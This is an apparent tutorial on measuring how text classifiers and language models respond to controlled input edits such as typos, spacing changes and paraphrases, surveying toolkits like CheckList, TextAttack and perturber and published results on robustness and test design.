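# Testing text classifiers and language models with graded text perturbations

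## What a text perturbation test is and what it measures

A text perturbation test measures how much a language system's answers depend on the exact form of its input. The tester takes texts with known answers, edits each one in a controlled way, such as adding typos or swapping a word for a synonym, and compares the system's answers before and after. The system fails if its answer changes after an edit that shouldn't affect it, or stays the same after an edit that should change it.

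Standard benchmarks consist of clean, carefully edited text, so they give little information about how models handle the typos, dropped words and odd spacing in real users' text. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied such edits to eight widely used benchmarks. Average performance fell by up to about 21%, and a single type of edit changed the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases. Model size made little difference. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful word-level edit (typos, stray spaces, split words) lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.5 by an average of 6.5 points and that of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning by 9.3 points. Open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters lost between 7.1 and 9.4 points. Both commercial models date from 2025 and have since had successors.

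### What goes in and what comes out

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set, such as "spam" or "not spam". A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write a reply, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A language model can also classify text: the tester either prompts it for a label or compares the probabilities it assigns to each candidate label.

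*Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) defines a classifier's robust accuracy as the probability that f(x′) = y′, where f is the model, x′ the edited text and y′ the correct label for x′. This label may differ from the correct label for the original text. There is no equally precise definition for free-form output, because someone must first decide whether two open-ended texts agree.

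Most current models never receive letters. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an integer ID, the ID looks up a vector of numbers, and those vectors are the model's input. Tokenizers generally give common words a token of their own and break rare strings into pieces, so a misspelling of a familiar word tends to fall apart. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, show how several tokenizers cut the word "doctor" before and after two letters change places:

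| Tokenizer | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | doctor | doct · ro |
| Llama-3.2 | doctor | do · ct · ro |
| mBERT | doctor | doc · tro |
| ByT5 (one token per byte) | d · o · c · t · o · r | d · o · c · t · r · o |

A person reading quickly may not notice the slip, but with any of the first three tokenizers, the model receives a sequence that no longer contains the original token. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured the effect across five tokenizer families in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*. With a tenth of the text corrupted, replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a whole word changed 1.0 to 1.7.

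The harm an edit does depends on more than the number of tokens it changes. When Tao and colleagues compared edits that changed the token sequence by the same amount, word edits moved the model's internal representation of a sentence about three times as far as character edits did. Substituting one real word for another can also cause errors, even when neither word is split into several tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is", each a single token, and 6 of their 14 small models answered incorrectly.

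Models also repair some of the damage internally. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, checked whether Llama2-7B's internal representations matched the intended word. When they split a correctly spelled word into several tokens, the best layer's representation matched the original word more than 80% of the time. When a typo caused the split, it matched about 40% of the time. The wrong letters therefore seem to make the word harder to recover than splitting alone does.

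### The terms, applied to one review

Take the hotel review "The room was clean but the staff were not helpful", and a classifier that labels the guest's opinion of the staff as positive or negative. The correct label is negative. (A label for the whole stay would be arguable, since the guest liked the room.) Here is one edit from each of the main families:

| Family | Edited review |
|---|---|
| Typo | The room was clean but the staff were not hlepful |
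| Spacing | The room was clean but the st aff were not helpful |
| Word substitution | The room was clean but the employees were not helpful |
| Paraphrase | The staff were no help, although the room was clean |
| Dialect transformation | The room was clean but the staff wasn't no help |

The dialect version uses negative concord, a feature of African American English and many other varieties, in which two negative words express one negation. All five versions keep the label negative. A change of prompt format, by contrast, alters only the text around the review, for instance by turning the field name "Review:" into "REVIEW -".

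Researchers group perturbations into families differently. Romanou and colleagues use four groups, whereas Tran (2026), in *perturber*, a software catalogue of 68 edits, uses eleven, one of which returns the text unchanged as a control. Tran also warns that two studies may use "typos" to mean different edits. The terms below are used just as inconsistently, so fixed definitions help.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
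|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | A controlled edit of an input text, made to see whether the output changes as it should | "helpful" becomes "hlepful" |
| Perturbation family | A group of edits that work in the same way | All typos |
| Severity level | A step on a stated scale of how strongly the tester has applied an edit | One, two or three misspelt words |
| Meaning preservation | The edited text says the same thing as the original to a human reader | "staff" becomes "employees" |
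| Answer preservation | The correct label is the same after the edit, even if some meaning or style has changed | "The room was dirty and the staff were not helpful" is still negative about the staff |
| Flip | An item whose correctness changes after the edit, in either direction | Right on the original, wrong on "hlepful" |
| Average-case score | The share of edited versions that the model answers correctly | Four of the five versions right: 0.8 |
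| Worst-case score | A score that counts an item only if the model answers every version correctly | Four of the five versions right: 0 |

Meaning preservation and answer preservation are easy to confuse, and published terms do not always distinguish them. Romanou and colleagues call an edit "semantics-preserving" when it leaves the expected answer unchanged and removes no information that the question needs, which is answer preservation. Tran instead used an LLM judge, a language model that classifies whether two texts mean the same thing. The judge often marked an added emotional opening as a change in the message, even though the opening adds nothing to the task.

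Counting flips between right and wrong answers reveals changes that overall accuracy can miss, because gains and losses cancel. In Tran's tests on 1,172 school science questions, swapping easily confused words such as "of" and "off" barely changed any model's accuracy, yet about fifty answers changed on each model. One model correctly picked wind as the item that is not a form of precipitation, but picked snow when the question began "Which off the following". Work on images often counts any change of prediction as a "flip", including a change from one wrong answer to another, so those counts are not comparable with these.

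### Why text differs from images

Much of the method comes from computer vision. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test set of photographs altered by 15 types of corruption, including blur, fog and several kinds of noise, at five severity levels each. This design works because a tester can increase noise or blur gradually, usually without changing what the photograph shows.

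Severity levels have limits even for images. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the fifth level of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object. A ruined image usually has no readable answer, but an edited text can have a new one. Deleting "the" before "staff" in the hotel review leaves the label negative, while deleting "not" makes it positive. A scale that counts deleted words puts both edits at the same level because each removes one word.

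*PerturbScore* (2023) argues that robustness studies built on continuous changes do not suit text, which is made of separate symbols. One definition adapts the continuous approach to text by representing words as points in space and requiring the same output for every substitution within a small distance of the original. *The King is Naked* (2021) objects that this definition permits only local swaps of one word for another, which makes it hard, perhaps impossible, to test paraphrases. For example, the paraphrase of the hotel review moves the staff to the front and the room to the back, and no series of small substitutions describes that naturally.

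A change to an image can be too small for a person to see and still fool a classifier, but most edits to text are visible. Researchers therefore limit text edits by how much they change the meaning, as Wang and colleagues observe. Judging a change in meaning takes a person, or a model used in place of one, while testers can measure a change to an image in pixels.

### Two difficulties

Severity in text has no natural scale, and the same percentage of edits can have very different effects in different families of perturbation. Tao and colleagues tested nine sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into a vector for comparing meanings. The models kept 87 to 89% of their clean score when 10% of words were deleted, but 51 to 63% when 10% of characters were replaced. A stronger edit is also more likely to change the correct answer, so a falling score may reflect bad test items as well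 as a weak model. Testers therefore have to track the valid share, the fraction of edited texts whose correct answer is unchanged, as they raise the severity.

The result also depends on the prompt format and the scoring rule, sometimes as much as on the edits. In *Brittlebench*, padding the start and end of the prompt with characters such as spaces, quotation marks or line breaks lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by up to 21.6 points on average, compared with 9.4 points for the worst word-level edit. GPT-5 showed the reverse pattern, losing 0.8 points to padding and 9.3 to word-level edits. A robustness figure from a single format may therefore depend heavily on that format, so testers also report the spread, the gap between a model's best and worst scores over equivalent formats.

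The choice of score can even reverse which edit looks more damaging. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) corrupted 30% of the input to GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in several ways. Replacing characters changed the generated text more than replacing tokens did (0.88 against 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1), but replacing tokens gave a higher negative log-likelihood (8.6 against 7.2), a score that rises as the model predicts text less well.

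### Random edits and searched edits

A tester can draw edits at random or search for the ones that do most harm to a particular model. Hendrycks and Dietterich write the two aims for images as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\,[P(f(c(x)) = y)] \quad \text{and} \quad \min_{\|\delta\| < b} P(f(x+\delta) = y).$$

The expression on the left averages accuracy over a set C of corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in practice. It estimates everyday reliability if the mix of corruptions resembles what users type. The expression on the right is the lowest accuracy that any change δ of size at most b can cause. Text has no direct equivalent of adding δ, so a search tries replacement characters, words or tokens.

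In *Adv-BERT*, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) show that searched typos can reduce accuracy much more than random ones. Their classifier, built on the language model BERT, labelled film reviews as positive or negative with 92.9% accuracy. One typo in a randomly chosen word reduced that to 86.1%. For the searched typos, they found the most influential word by computing the gradient, which indicates how strongly each word affects the model's error. A typo in that word reduced accuracy to 69.0%, while one in the least influential word left it at 91.7%. Ten people who had three seconds per sentence noticed the searched typos in only about 16 sentences out of 100.

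The figure for random words probably also reflects some searching. The published algorithm tries several misspellings of the chosen word and keeps the most harmful, and ten typos in random words cut accuracy to 39.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Chan and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by putting searched and random tokens in the same positions. At each position, their search used the gradient to shortlist 50 replacement tokens, tried them, and kept the worst if it hurt the model's predictions. At both strengths tested, 5% and 30%, the searched tokens did more harm on all six models, although the largest had only about 1.5 billion parameters.

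A search may not find the true worst case. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the search for influential words stopped lowering accuracy at 53.0%, after seven typos, because it kept returning to words it had already misspelt. Typos in random words lowered accuracy further. Accuracy measured with a search is therefore an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, and so is a worst-case score over five prepared versions of a review.

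Searched edits are also specific to the model that the search targeted. Sun and colleagues searched for typos that lowered BERT's accuracy, then tested those typos on a simpler classifier based on GloVe word vectors. One typo per review lowered that classifier's accuracy only from 85.4% to 79.0%, while BERT lost more than twenty points to the same kind of attack. This gap doesn't establish which model is more accurate in the worst case, because that would require a separate search against each model and nobody had searched for the GloVe classifier's own weak spots.

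## State what each edit should do, and choose a toolkit

Before running the model, a tester has to write down what each edit should do to the output. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software package for doing this systematically. CheckList is based on behavioural testing in software engineering, which checks what a program does with chosen inputs without looking at its internal structure. The method therefore also works on commercial services whose owners keep the model private.

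CheckList arranges tests in a matrix. Each row is a linguistic capability that the task requires, and each column is a type of test. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest starting with ten capabilities: vocabulary, taxonomy (synonyms and antonyms), robustness to typos and irrelevant additions, named entities, fairness, the order of events, negation, coreference (whom "he" or "she" refers to), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logic. Testers add rows for their own task and leave a cell empty where no sensible test exists.

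### The three types of test

A minimum functionality test is a set of short, simple examples with known labels, such as "The food is not poor", which a model should label positive or neutral. It resembles a unit test in programming and involves no edit. It is used to catch models that do well on complicated texts by relying on shortcuts.

An invariance test applies an edit that should not change the label and requires the prediction to stay the same. In a directional test, the tester states which way the output should move. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. The tester can also specify the expected label. Suppose the task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates, and both ask for the population of England. Changing "England" to "Turkey" in one of them should produce the label "not duplicates".

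Invariance and directional tests compare two outputs of the same model, so they need no labelled data, and Ribeiro and colleagues could run them on raw tweets. However, a model passes an invariance test if it gives the same wrong answer twice. Using labelled originals or adding minimum functionality tests catches these errors.

The result of each test is a failure rate, the share of cases in which the output breaks the expectation. For models that output a score, the tester also has to choose a tolerance. If s(x) is the probability that a model gives to positive sentiment and f(x) is its predicted label, the CheckList rules for sentiment amount to

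$$\text{invariance failure: } f(x') \neq f(x) \ \text{ and } \ |s(x') - s(x)| > 0.1$$

$$\text{directional failure after adding a negative phrase: } s(x') - s(x) > 0.1.$$

If a classifier labels every score above 0.5 positive, a typo that moves the score from 0.47 to 0.53 changes the label but passes CheckList's invariance test, because the change is small. The invariance failure rate can therefore be lower than the share of texts whose label changes. Adding "You are lame." fails if it raises the score from 0.20 to 0.35, even though the label stays negative.

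To produce many cases quickly, testers write templates with slots, such as "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}", and a lexicon, or word list, for each slot. The software generates every combination, so three negations, four verbs and ten things give 120 sentences. The language model RoBERTa can suggest words for a slot. Its suggestions for "I really ___ the flight" included "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", which mix positive and negative words, so a person still has to sort them into positive, negative and neutral lists.

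### What CheckList found

In November 2019 Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial sentiment analysis services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with BERT and RoBERTa models trained on film reviews. BERT had scored 92.7% and RoBERTa 94.8% on their usual benchmark. The table lists some of the failure rates in per cent (MFT stands for minimum functionality test).

| Test | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
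|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence ("The company is Australian") | MFT | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
| Negated negative ("The food is not poor") | MFT | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Negation at the end ("I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't") | MFT | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Swap two neighbouring characters | Invariance | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
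| Add a random web address or user name | Invariance | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Change a place name | Invariance | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Add a negative phrase | Directional | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

The negation rows show failures that a single accuracy figure can hide. BERT was right on 91.5% of the benchmark reviews that contained a negation, yet it failed 84.8% of the simple sentences with the negation at the end. In the first row, the high failure rates for BERT and RoBERTa mostly reflect the test design. The testers expected "neutral" predictions, which they defined as a probability between one third and two thirds, but both models had been trained only on positive and negative labels.

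The same approach worked on other tasks. BERT and RoBERTa detected duplicate questions with about 91% accuracy, but swapping two neighbouring letters in a question made them fail in 18.2% and 12.0% of cases. Reversing the order of the two questions changed 4.4% and 2.2% of predictions. In reading comprehension, adding a typo to the question made a larger version of BERT fail in 11.6% of cases. These models are years old, so the rates illustrate the method but are weak evidence about current systems.

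Passing a test is also weak evidence. The commercial services correctly labelled sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues conclude only that the services were not unfair enough to fail such a simple test.

### Does the matrix help testers?

Ribeiro and colleagues first tried CheckList with the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service, which already had benchmarks for negation and emojis. In about five hours, the team thought of roughly 30 tests, half of them minimum functionality tests, and implemented about 20. They found many bugs they had not known about. The team also thought of cases that were new to the researchers, such as hashtags that run words together ("#IHateYou") and implied negation ("I wish it was good").

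In a more controlled study, 18 people with experience in language processing, 8 from industry and 10 from universities, had two hours to test BERT on detecting duplicate questions. One third worked unaided, one third received descriptions of the capabilities, and one third received both the descriptions and the template tools. The table shows averages per person. A "bug" is a test whose failures the participant rated at least 3 on a five-point severity scale, meaning they were worth investigating and fixing.

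| Group | Tests written | Cases per test | Capabilities covered | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 5.8 | 7.3 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Capability list | 10.2 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Capability list and templates | 13.5 | 198.0 | 7.8 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came with the list of capabilities. Adding templates multiplied the number of test cases by about forty, but the number of bugs found rose only from 5.5 to 6.2. That rise is small compared with the variation within the groups (±1.7 and ±0.9), and each group had only six people. Participants rated the severity of their own bugs, though a new rater gave nearly identical totals. They wrote only minimum functionality tests, so the experiment doesn't show how well people devise invariance and directional tests.

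### A matrix for the hotel review

Here is a small matrix for the review "The room was clean but the staff were not helpful" and the classifier that labels the guest's opinion of the staff.

| Capability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | "The staff were rude": negative | "clean" becomes "tidy": same label | Add "The porter was lovely": score no more negative |
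| Robustness | "The staff were hlepful": positive | "helpful" becomes "hlepful": same label | None, because a typo has no expected direction |
| Negation | "The staff were never helpful": negative | "not helpful" becomes "unhelpful": same label | Delete "not": label becomes positive |
| Time | "The staff used to be rude but are now kind": positive | Add "last May": same label | Add "By Sunday the staff were very helpful": score no more negative |
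| Whom the opinion concerns | "The guests were rude but the staff were kind": positive | "clean but" becomes "dirty and": same label | Move "not" from the staff to the room: label becomes positive |

The dirty-room edit is in the invariance column only because the task is about the staff. For a classifier that labels the whole stay, the same edit is a directional test in which the score should not become more positive.

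### Write the expectation before the edit

The expected result of an edit depends on the task, and even an edit that preserves meaning can change the correct answer. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" should not change a sentiment classifier's output. But if the task is to sort passages into Modern and Early Modern English, the swap can change the correct label, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*.

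Even for a known task, it can be unclear whether an edit should change the label. *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (2022) has a table of possible edits with separate entries for sentiment and topic. Negating a negative clause changes the sentiment label but not the topic. Removing an exclamation mark probably changes the sentiment label, while adding one probably does not, and both entries have an asterisk to show that either could go the other way. For edits like these, a tester has to decide text by text whether the label should change, or leave the edits out.

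If testers look at the output before deciding what to expect, almost any result can seem reasonable. A tester who removes an exclamation mark can call the model "sensitive to tone" if the score falls and "robust" if it doesn't change. Both outcomes then count as passes, so the failure rate is meaningless. A usable expectation includes the task, the required relation between the two outputs, the tolerance, and all the acceptable answers if there is more than one.

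Scoring a model correctly depends on knowing whether each edit should change the label. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *TextFlint*, a paper on a toolkit of the same name, tested ten classifiers that label a restaurant review's opinion of one aspect of a meal. If the target is the burgers in "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries", one edit reverses the target opinion ("Terrible burgers, but crispy fries") and should change the label, while another reverses the opinion of the fries ("Tasty burgers, but soggy fries") and should not. Reversing the non-target opinion lowered average accuracy from 87.8% to 67.7%. Reversing the target opinion lowered it from 86.8% to 31.2%, measured against the new labels. A tester who kept the old labels after reversing the target opinion would have counted every wrongly unchanged answer as correct.

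### What the toolkits contain and check

CheckList includes general edits such as character swaps, contractions and name changes. Five other toolkits offer wider collections and differ most in how they check the edited text and how easily someone else can repeat the test.

| Toolkit | Contents | Check on the edited text | Help with repeating a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFlint | 20 general and 60 task-specific transformations, 4 ways of selecting subsets, 16 attack recipes | Human ratings and automatic similarity scores | Configuration file |
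| Robustness Gym | Subsets, transformations, attacks and existing test sets in one interface | Depends on where the edit comes from | Versioned test suites with the history of each dataset |
| NL-Augmenter | 117 transformations and 23 filters | Peer review of sample outputs, plus descriptive tags | Seed and test cases for each transformation |
| TextAttack | Attack recipes and ready-made edits | Constraints that the tester selects | Named recipes |
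| perturber | 68 perturbations in 11 families | An LLM judge's verdict on meaning | Seed in every call |

The totals are not strictly comparable. Some entries in NL-Augmenter and TextAttack contain several smaller edits. The 68 entries in perturber include the unchanged control and six rewrites of JSON Schema, a format for describing structured data.

**TextFlint** is the natural choice when the edit should change the answer, because its task-specific transformations include reversals like those in the restaurant reviews. It covers 12 tasks and works in English and Chinese. It can also select subsets of a dataset, such as the longest or shortest fifth of the texts.

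For each transformation, Wang and colleagues had three native speakers rate both texts in 100 pairs of original and edited text, scoring grammaticality and plausibility from 1 to 5. Average grammaticality fell from 3.95 to 3.83 and average plausibility from 3.85 to 3.79, but some drops were much larger. Simulated scanning errors lowered grammaticality by 1.03 points on the restaurant-style task. The paper gives 0.48 as the largest fall in plausibility, but its results also show a fall from 4.14 to 3.54 when the edit joined sentences together in a test of finding names. Neither rating measures whether the edit preserved the label. For example, adding "not" to "The staff were helpful" reverses the sentiment but leaves the sentence just as grammatical and plausible.

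**NL-Augmenter** (Dhole, Gangal and colleagues) has the largest collection. Volunteers submitted 170 pieces of code, and the organisers accepted 117 transformations and 23 filters, which select texts with a given property, such as questions about a quantity. At least two reviewers examined each transformation and its sample outputs, and the project rejected transformations that changed labels without tracking the change. Each transformation also has tags, including one for whether it preserves meaning, but people assigned these by judgement.

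The tags do not predict how much an edit lowers a model's score. On short film reviews, 22 transformations tagged "always preserved" lowered RoBERTa's score by an average of 9.8 points, while 20 tagged "possibly changed" lowered it by an average of 5.5. Dhole and colleagues also report the transformation rate, which is the share of texts that an edit altered. One transformation had no effect on the score, but it altered only about 1% of the film reviews, so the result is little evidence of robustness. Testers should also report this rate when an edit needs a particular kind of word, such as a date or a place name.

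**TextAttack** is suited to finding the most harmful edit. Each attack has four parts: a goal that defines success, a transformation that generates possible edits, constraints that rule some of them out, and a search method that chooses among the rest. A recipe packages a published attack's four parts under one name. TextAttack can also edit text without attacking a model. According to its documentation, its transformations do not perfectly preserve grammar or meaning.

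The sample output on the TextAttack package page shows this. One ready-made edit replaces words with near neighbours in a word-vector space, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. It turned "cannot adequately describe" into "significant adequately describe", removing the negation, and copied the original "positive" label into the new file. It also changed a "refreshingly different slice of asian cinema" into "a pleasantly several slice of asia cinema". Someone has to check such texts before using them in a test.

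**Robustness Gym** (Goel, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) helps most when a test combines several sources. It wraps TextAttack and another library, nlpaug, and stores the resulting datasets in a versioned test bench. Each dataset keeps a record of its source and the steps that produced it, so another person can retrace those steps even without the original code. Better reporting was needed, since only 6% of 3,301 models on the sharing site Hugging Face had a description containing any evaluation results.

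**perturber**, which IBM released in October 2026, deliberately runs no model and computes no score. Each call applies one perturbation to one text, using the perturbation's name, its parameters and a seed, the number that fixes the random choices. Tran repeated 63 perturbations that involve no language model 20 times across five seeds, and the same seed always produced the same output. The Python library and the network service also produced the same text in all 378 comparisons. This makes perturber a good default for typos, spacing, layout and similar edits. The catalogue flags eight entries, including hidden instructions, as unsuitable for robustness tests because they change more than the surface of the text.

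For the hotel classifier, a reasonable combination would be CheckList's matrix and templates for the expectations, perturber for surface edits, and TextFlint's approach for reversing opinions. TextAttack is needed only if the test includes a search.

### Which toolkits are still maintained

Perturber is new, and TextAttack has been updated fairly recently. In April 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the last change to TextAttack's code as July 2024. By November 2026, the package page included an attack called "leap" that was missing from the earlier description, so development continued after April 2025.

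Before building on TextFlint, Robustness Gym or NL-Augmenter, a tester should check the date of the last code change and try installing the toolkit with a current version of Python, because the papers that introduced these toolkits don't show whether they are still maintained. Goel and colleagues called Robustness Gym "under active development", but that was in 2021. An abandoned toolkit can still supply definitions or ready-made data. Gui, Wang and colleagues (2021), in a longer paper also called *TextFlint*, describe 6,903 edited datasets that the project offered for download.

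### One name, several edits

Tran's warning about the word "typos" also applies to toolkits. In CheckList, a typo swaps two adjacent characters, while TextAttack's general character edit also substitutes, deletes and inserts characters. The perturber catalogue has three versions: plain character-level typos, "realistic" typos that include keyboard slips and phonetic spellings, and typos that a language model writes while rephrasing the text. For direct comparison with one earlier study, perturber can also run ten edits from the original *Brittlebench* code.

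An edit can change between versions of the same toolkit. TextAttack's *Releases* page lists a change called "Consistent word swap" and a bug fix for keyboard typos in version 0.3.10, so the same command may produce different texts before and after that update. An edit's definition can also depend on another project's code. For details of one Chinese synonym edit, the documentation of CRFM HELM, a framework for evaluating language models, refers readers to the main branch of NL-Augmenter, where the code can change at any time.

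When a tester chains edits, their order matters. In Tran's example, capitalising each word of "hello world" and then removing the space gives "HelloWorld". Removing the space first leaves only one word to capitalise, which gives "Helloworld".

A report should therefore record at least the following for every edit.

| Record | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Toolkit and version | TextAttack 0.3.10 | Updates can change what an edit does |
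| Exact name | `realistic_typos` in perturber | "Typos" covers several different edits |
| All parameters, including defaults | `trans_p` = 0.3 for TextFlint's scanning errors | The same edit can be mild or severe |
| Seed | 0 | Another seed may alter different words |
| Order of chained edits | Capitalise, then remove the space | The reverse order gives another text |
| Expected result and tolerance | Same label, ignoring score changes up to 0.1 | Without it, nobody can recompute the failure rate |

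A seed is not enough to reproduce an edit written by a language model. Sixteen perturbations in perturber, including paraphrases and changes of register, depend on an outside model, and Tran does not guarantee that they will produce the same text twice. For these, the tester should save the edited texts and the name and version of the model that wrote them. Saving the texts is useful for all other edits too, because a reviewer can then inspect exactly what the model being tested received.

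## Build typos, spacing and other character-level edits

Character-level edits change a text's spelling, spacing or layout but not its wording. Software can produce thousands of them in seconds, and most leave the correct answer unchanged. However, changing one character in a number, a name or a short word such as "not" can change the answer, so a tester has to decide what to protect before editing.

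### The operators, applied to the hotel review

An operator is a rule for making one small change. The table shows the common operators applied to "The room was clean but the staff were not helpful". Each edited version should still be negative about the staff. The symbol ␣ marks a space.

| Operator | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Remove one character | helpfl |
| Insert | Add one character | helpfuil |
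| Replace | Put any other character in its place | helpzul |
| Adjacent key | Replace a character with its neighbour on the keyboard | cleam |
| Swap | Exchange two neighbouring characters | hlepful |
| Repeat | Type a character more than once | roooom |
| Phonetic misspelling | Spell the word as it sounds | cleen |
| Look-alike | Use a character with a similar shape | cl3an |
| Casing | Change capitals and small letters | THE ROOM WAS CLEAN |
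| Split | Put a space inside a word | help ful |
| Merge | Remove the space between two words | thestaff |
| Extra space | Double a space | staff␣␣were |
| Padding | Add characters before and after the text | """ The room … helpful """ |
| Line wrap | Break the line at a fixed width | A new line starts after "but the" |
| Markup | Add or remove formatting marks | \*\*The room\*\* was clean |

Even a simple operator such as swapping two letters needs exact rules. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents MulTypo, which generates typos in 12 languages using each language's keyboard layout. It swaps two letters only if different hands type them, because such swaps often happen when one hand types too early or too late. On an English keyboard, it can turn "helpful" into "hlepful", but it never swaps letters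 in "staff", "was" or "were", because the left hand types every letter in those words.

Published examples do not always follow the stated edit rules. Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, define replacement as an adjacent-key error, but their example changes "France" to "Frence", and the A and E keys are not adjacent. Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, a robustness test of 12 open models, print a sample question in which "when someone" has become "which slmeone", although their typo edit is meant to alter characters, not whole words. Reading a few dozen edited texts catches errors like these.

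Look-alike edits can change the tokens a model receives while the reader notices little or nothing. Tran's catalogue includes replacing a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter of the same shape, switching to full-width letters, and inserting invisible zero-width spaces. Some software undoes such edits before the text reaches the model. Unicode normalisation can turn full-width letters back into ordinary ones, and a classifier that lower-cases its input never receives a casing edit. Testers should compare the token sequences before and after the edit, and count a text as unedited if they are identical.

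The tester also has to state where any padding, wrapping or markup is applied, because padding the review is a different test from padding the whole prompt. A line break inside the review may look like the end of a field if the prompt gives each field its own line. A code fence may lead the model to treat the review as code.

### Choose words, then an operator

A typical sampling procedure has six steps:

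1. Split the task text into words and mark the protected ones.
2. Choose which of the remaining words to edit.
3. For each chosen word, draw an operator from a list with stated probabilities.
4. Draw a position in the word.
5. Apply the edit. Draw again if nothing changed, as when a swap hits the two f's in "staff".
6. Save the edited text, the seed and the list of edits.

An adjacent-key error can also produce another real word, such as "bit" for "but". These errors occur in real typing too, but they behave like word substitutions, so the tester should decide in advance whether to keep them.

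The simplest way to do step 2 is to choose each word independently with probability p, but this leaves many short texts unchanged. With "not" protected, the hotel review has nine eligible words, so at p = 0.1 the chance of no edits is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. Fixing the number of edits avoids this. MulTypo multiplies the typo rate by the number of words and rounds the result, so a 10% rate gives this ten-word review exactly one typo.

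MulTypo also favours long words, which attract more typos in practice. If |w| is the number of characters in a word, the probability of choosing word i is

$$P(w_i) = \frac{\sqrt{|w_i|}}{\sum_j \sqrt{|w_j|}}.$$

In the review, "helpful" has a 15% chance of receiving the first typo and "was" has 10%, while a uniform draw would give each word 11%. MulTypo halves a word's weight after each typo it receives, so if the first typo lands in "helpful", the chance that the second does too is about 8%. Within a word, MulTypo favours later positions over the first letters.

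Studies define the edit rate differently. Zhao and colleagues measure the share of words changed, as do Kodavali and Singh. Chan and colleagues measure the share of characters, and Ayadi and colleagues make 4 or 16 edits per prompt. If each character has a 5% chance of changing, a five-letter word has a 23% chance of containing an error, so a 5% character rate in one study can be harsher than a 10% word rate in another.

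### Protect what the answer depends on

The table shows how one unprotected edit can break a test item. Each of the keyboard slips involves neighbouring keys.

| Span | Original | After one edit | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | What do 3 nights at 90 euros cost? | What do 3 nights at 80 euros cost? | The answer changes from 270 to 240 |
| Formula | `2*3*4` | `234` | Removing Markdown deletes the multiplication signs |
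| Name | Tim has 3 keys and Tom has 5. How many has Tim? | … How many has Tom? | The answer changes from 3 to 5 |
| Chemical symbol | Co | CO | Cobalt becomes carbon monoxide |
| Negation | The staff were not helpful | The staff were hot helpful | The negation disappears and the label is unclear |
| Answer option | B. 2.5 m | B. 3.5 m | The option marked correct is now wrong |

A model that answers 240 to the edited hotel question has read it correctly, but the old answer key marks it wrong. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that damaged numbers were the main source of failures on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When a typo replaces one digit with another, no reader could recover the original number, so these items inflate the measured drop in accuracy.

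MulTypo skips any word that contains a number, whether in digits or spelled out, using a separate list for each language. Zhao and colleagues accept that this makes the typos slightly less realistic. They also add no typos to the instructions, so that the test measures how the model handles typos in the input, not whether it can still identify the task.

Typo tests should also leave the answer options unedited. Kodavali and Singh did this, and edited the options in a separate experiment. Replacing the correct option with "None of these" lowered phi-4's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 76.9% to 33.8%. Typos in half the words of each question lowered it only to 70.1%. On MUSR, a set of reasoning problems about short stories, the same replacement raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 34.4% to 66.7%. Kodavali and Singh observed that models favour "None of these" when there are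 only two or three options. Edits to the options can therefore measure a preference for certain answers instead of robustness to noise.

If a tester protected every word that matters to the label, the typos would only hit words that the classifier could ignore. In the hotel review, "not" needs protection because a typo can remove the negation, but "helpful" does not, since readers easily recognise "hlepful".

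### Errors people make and errors software makes

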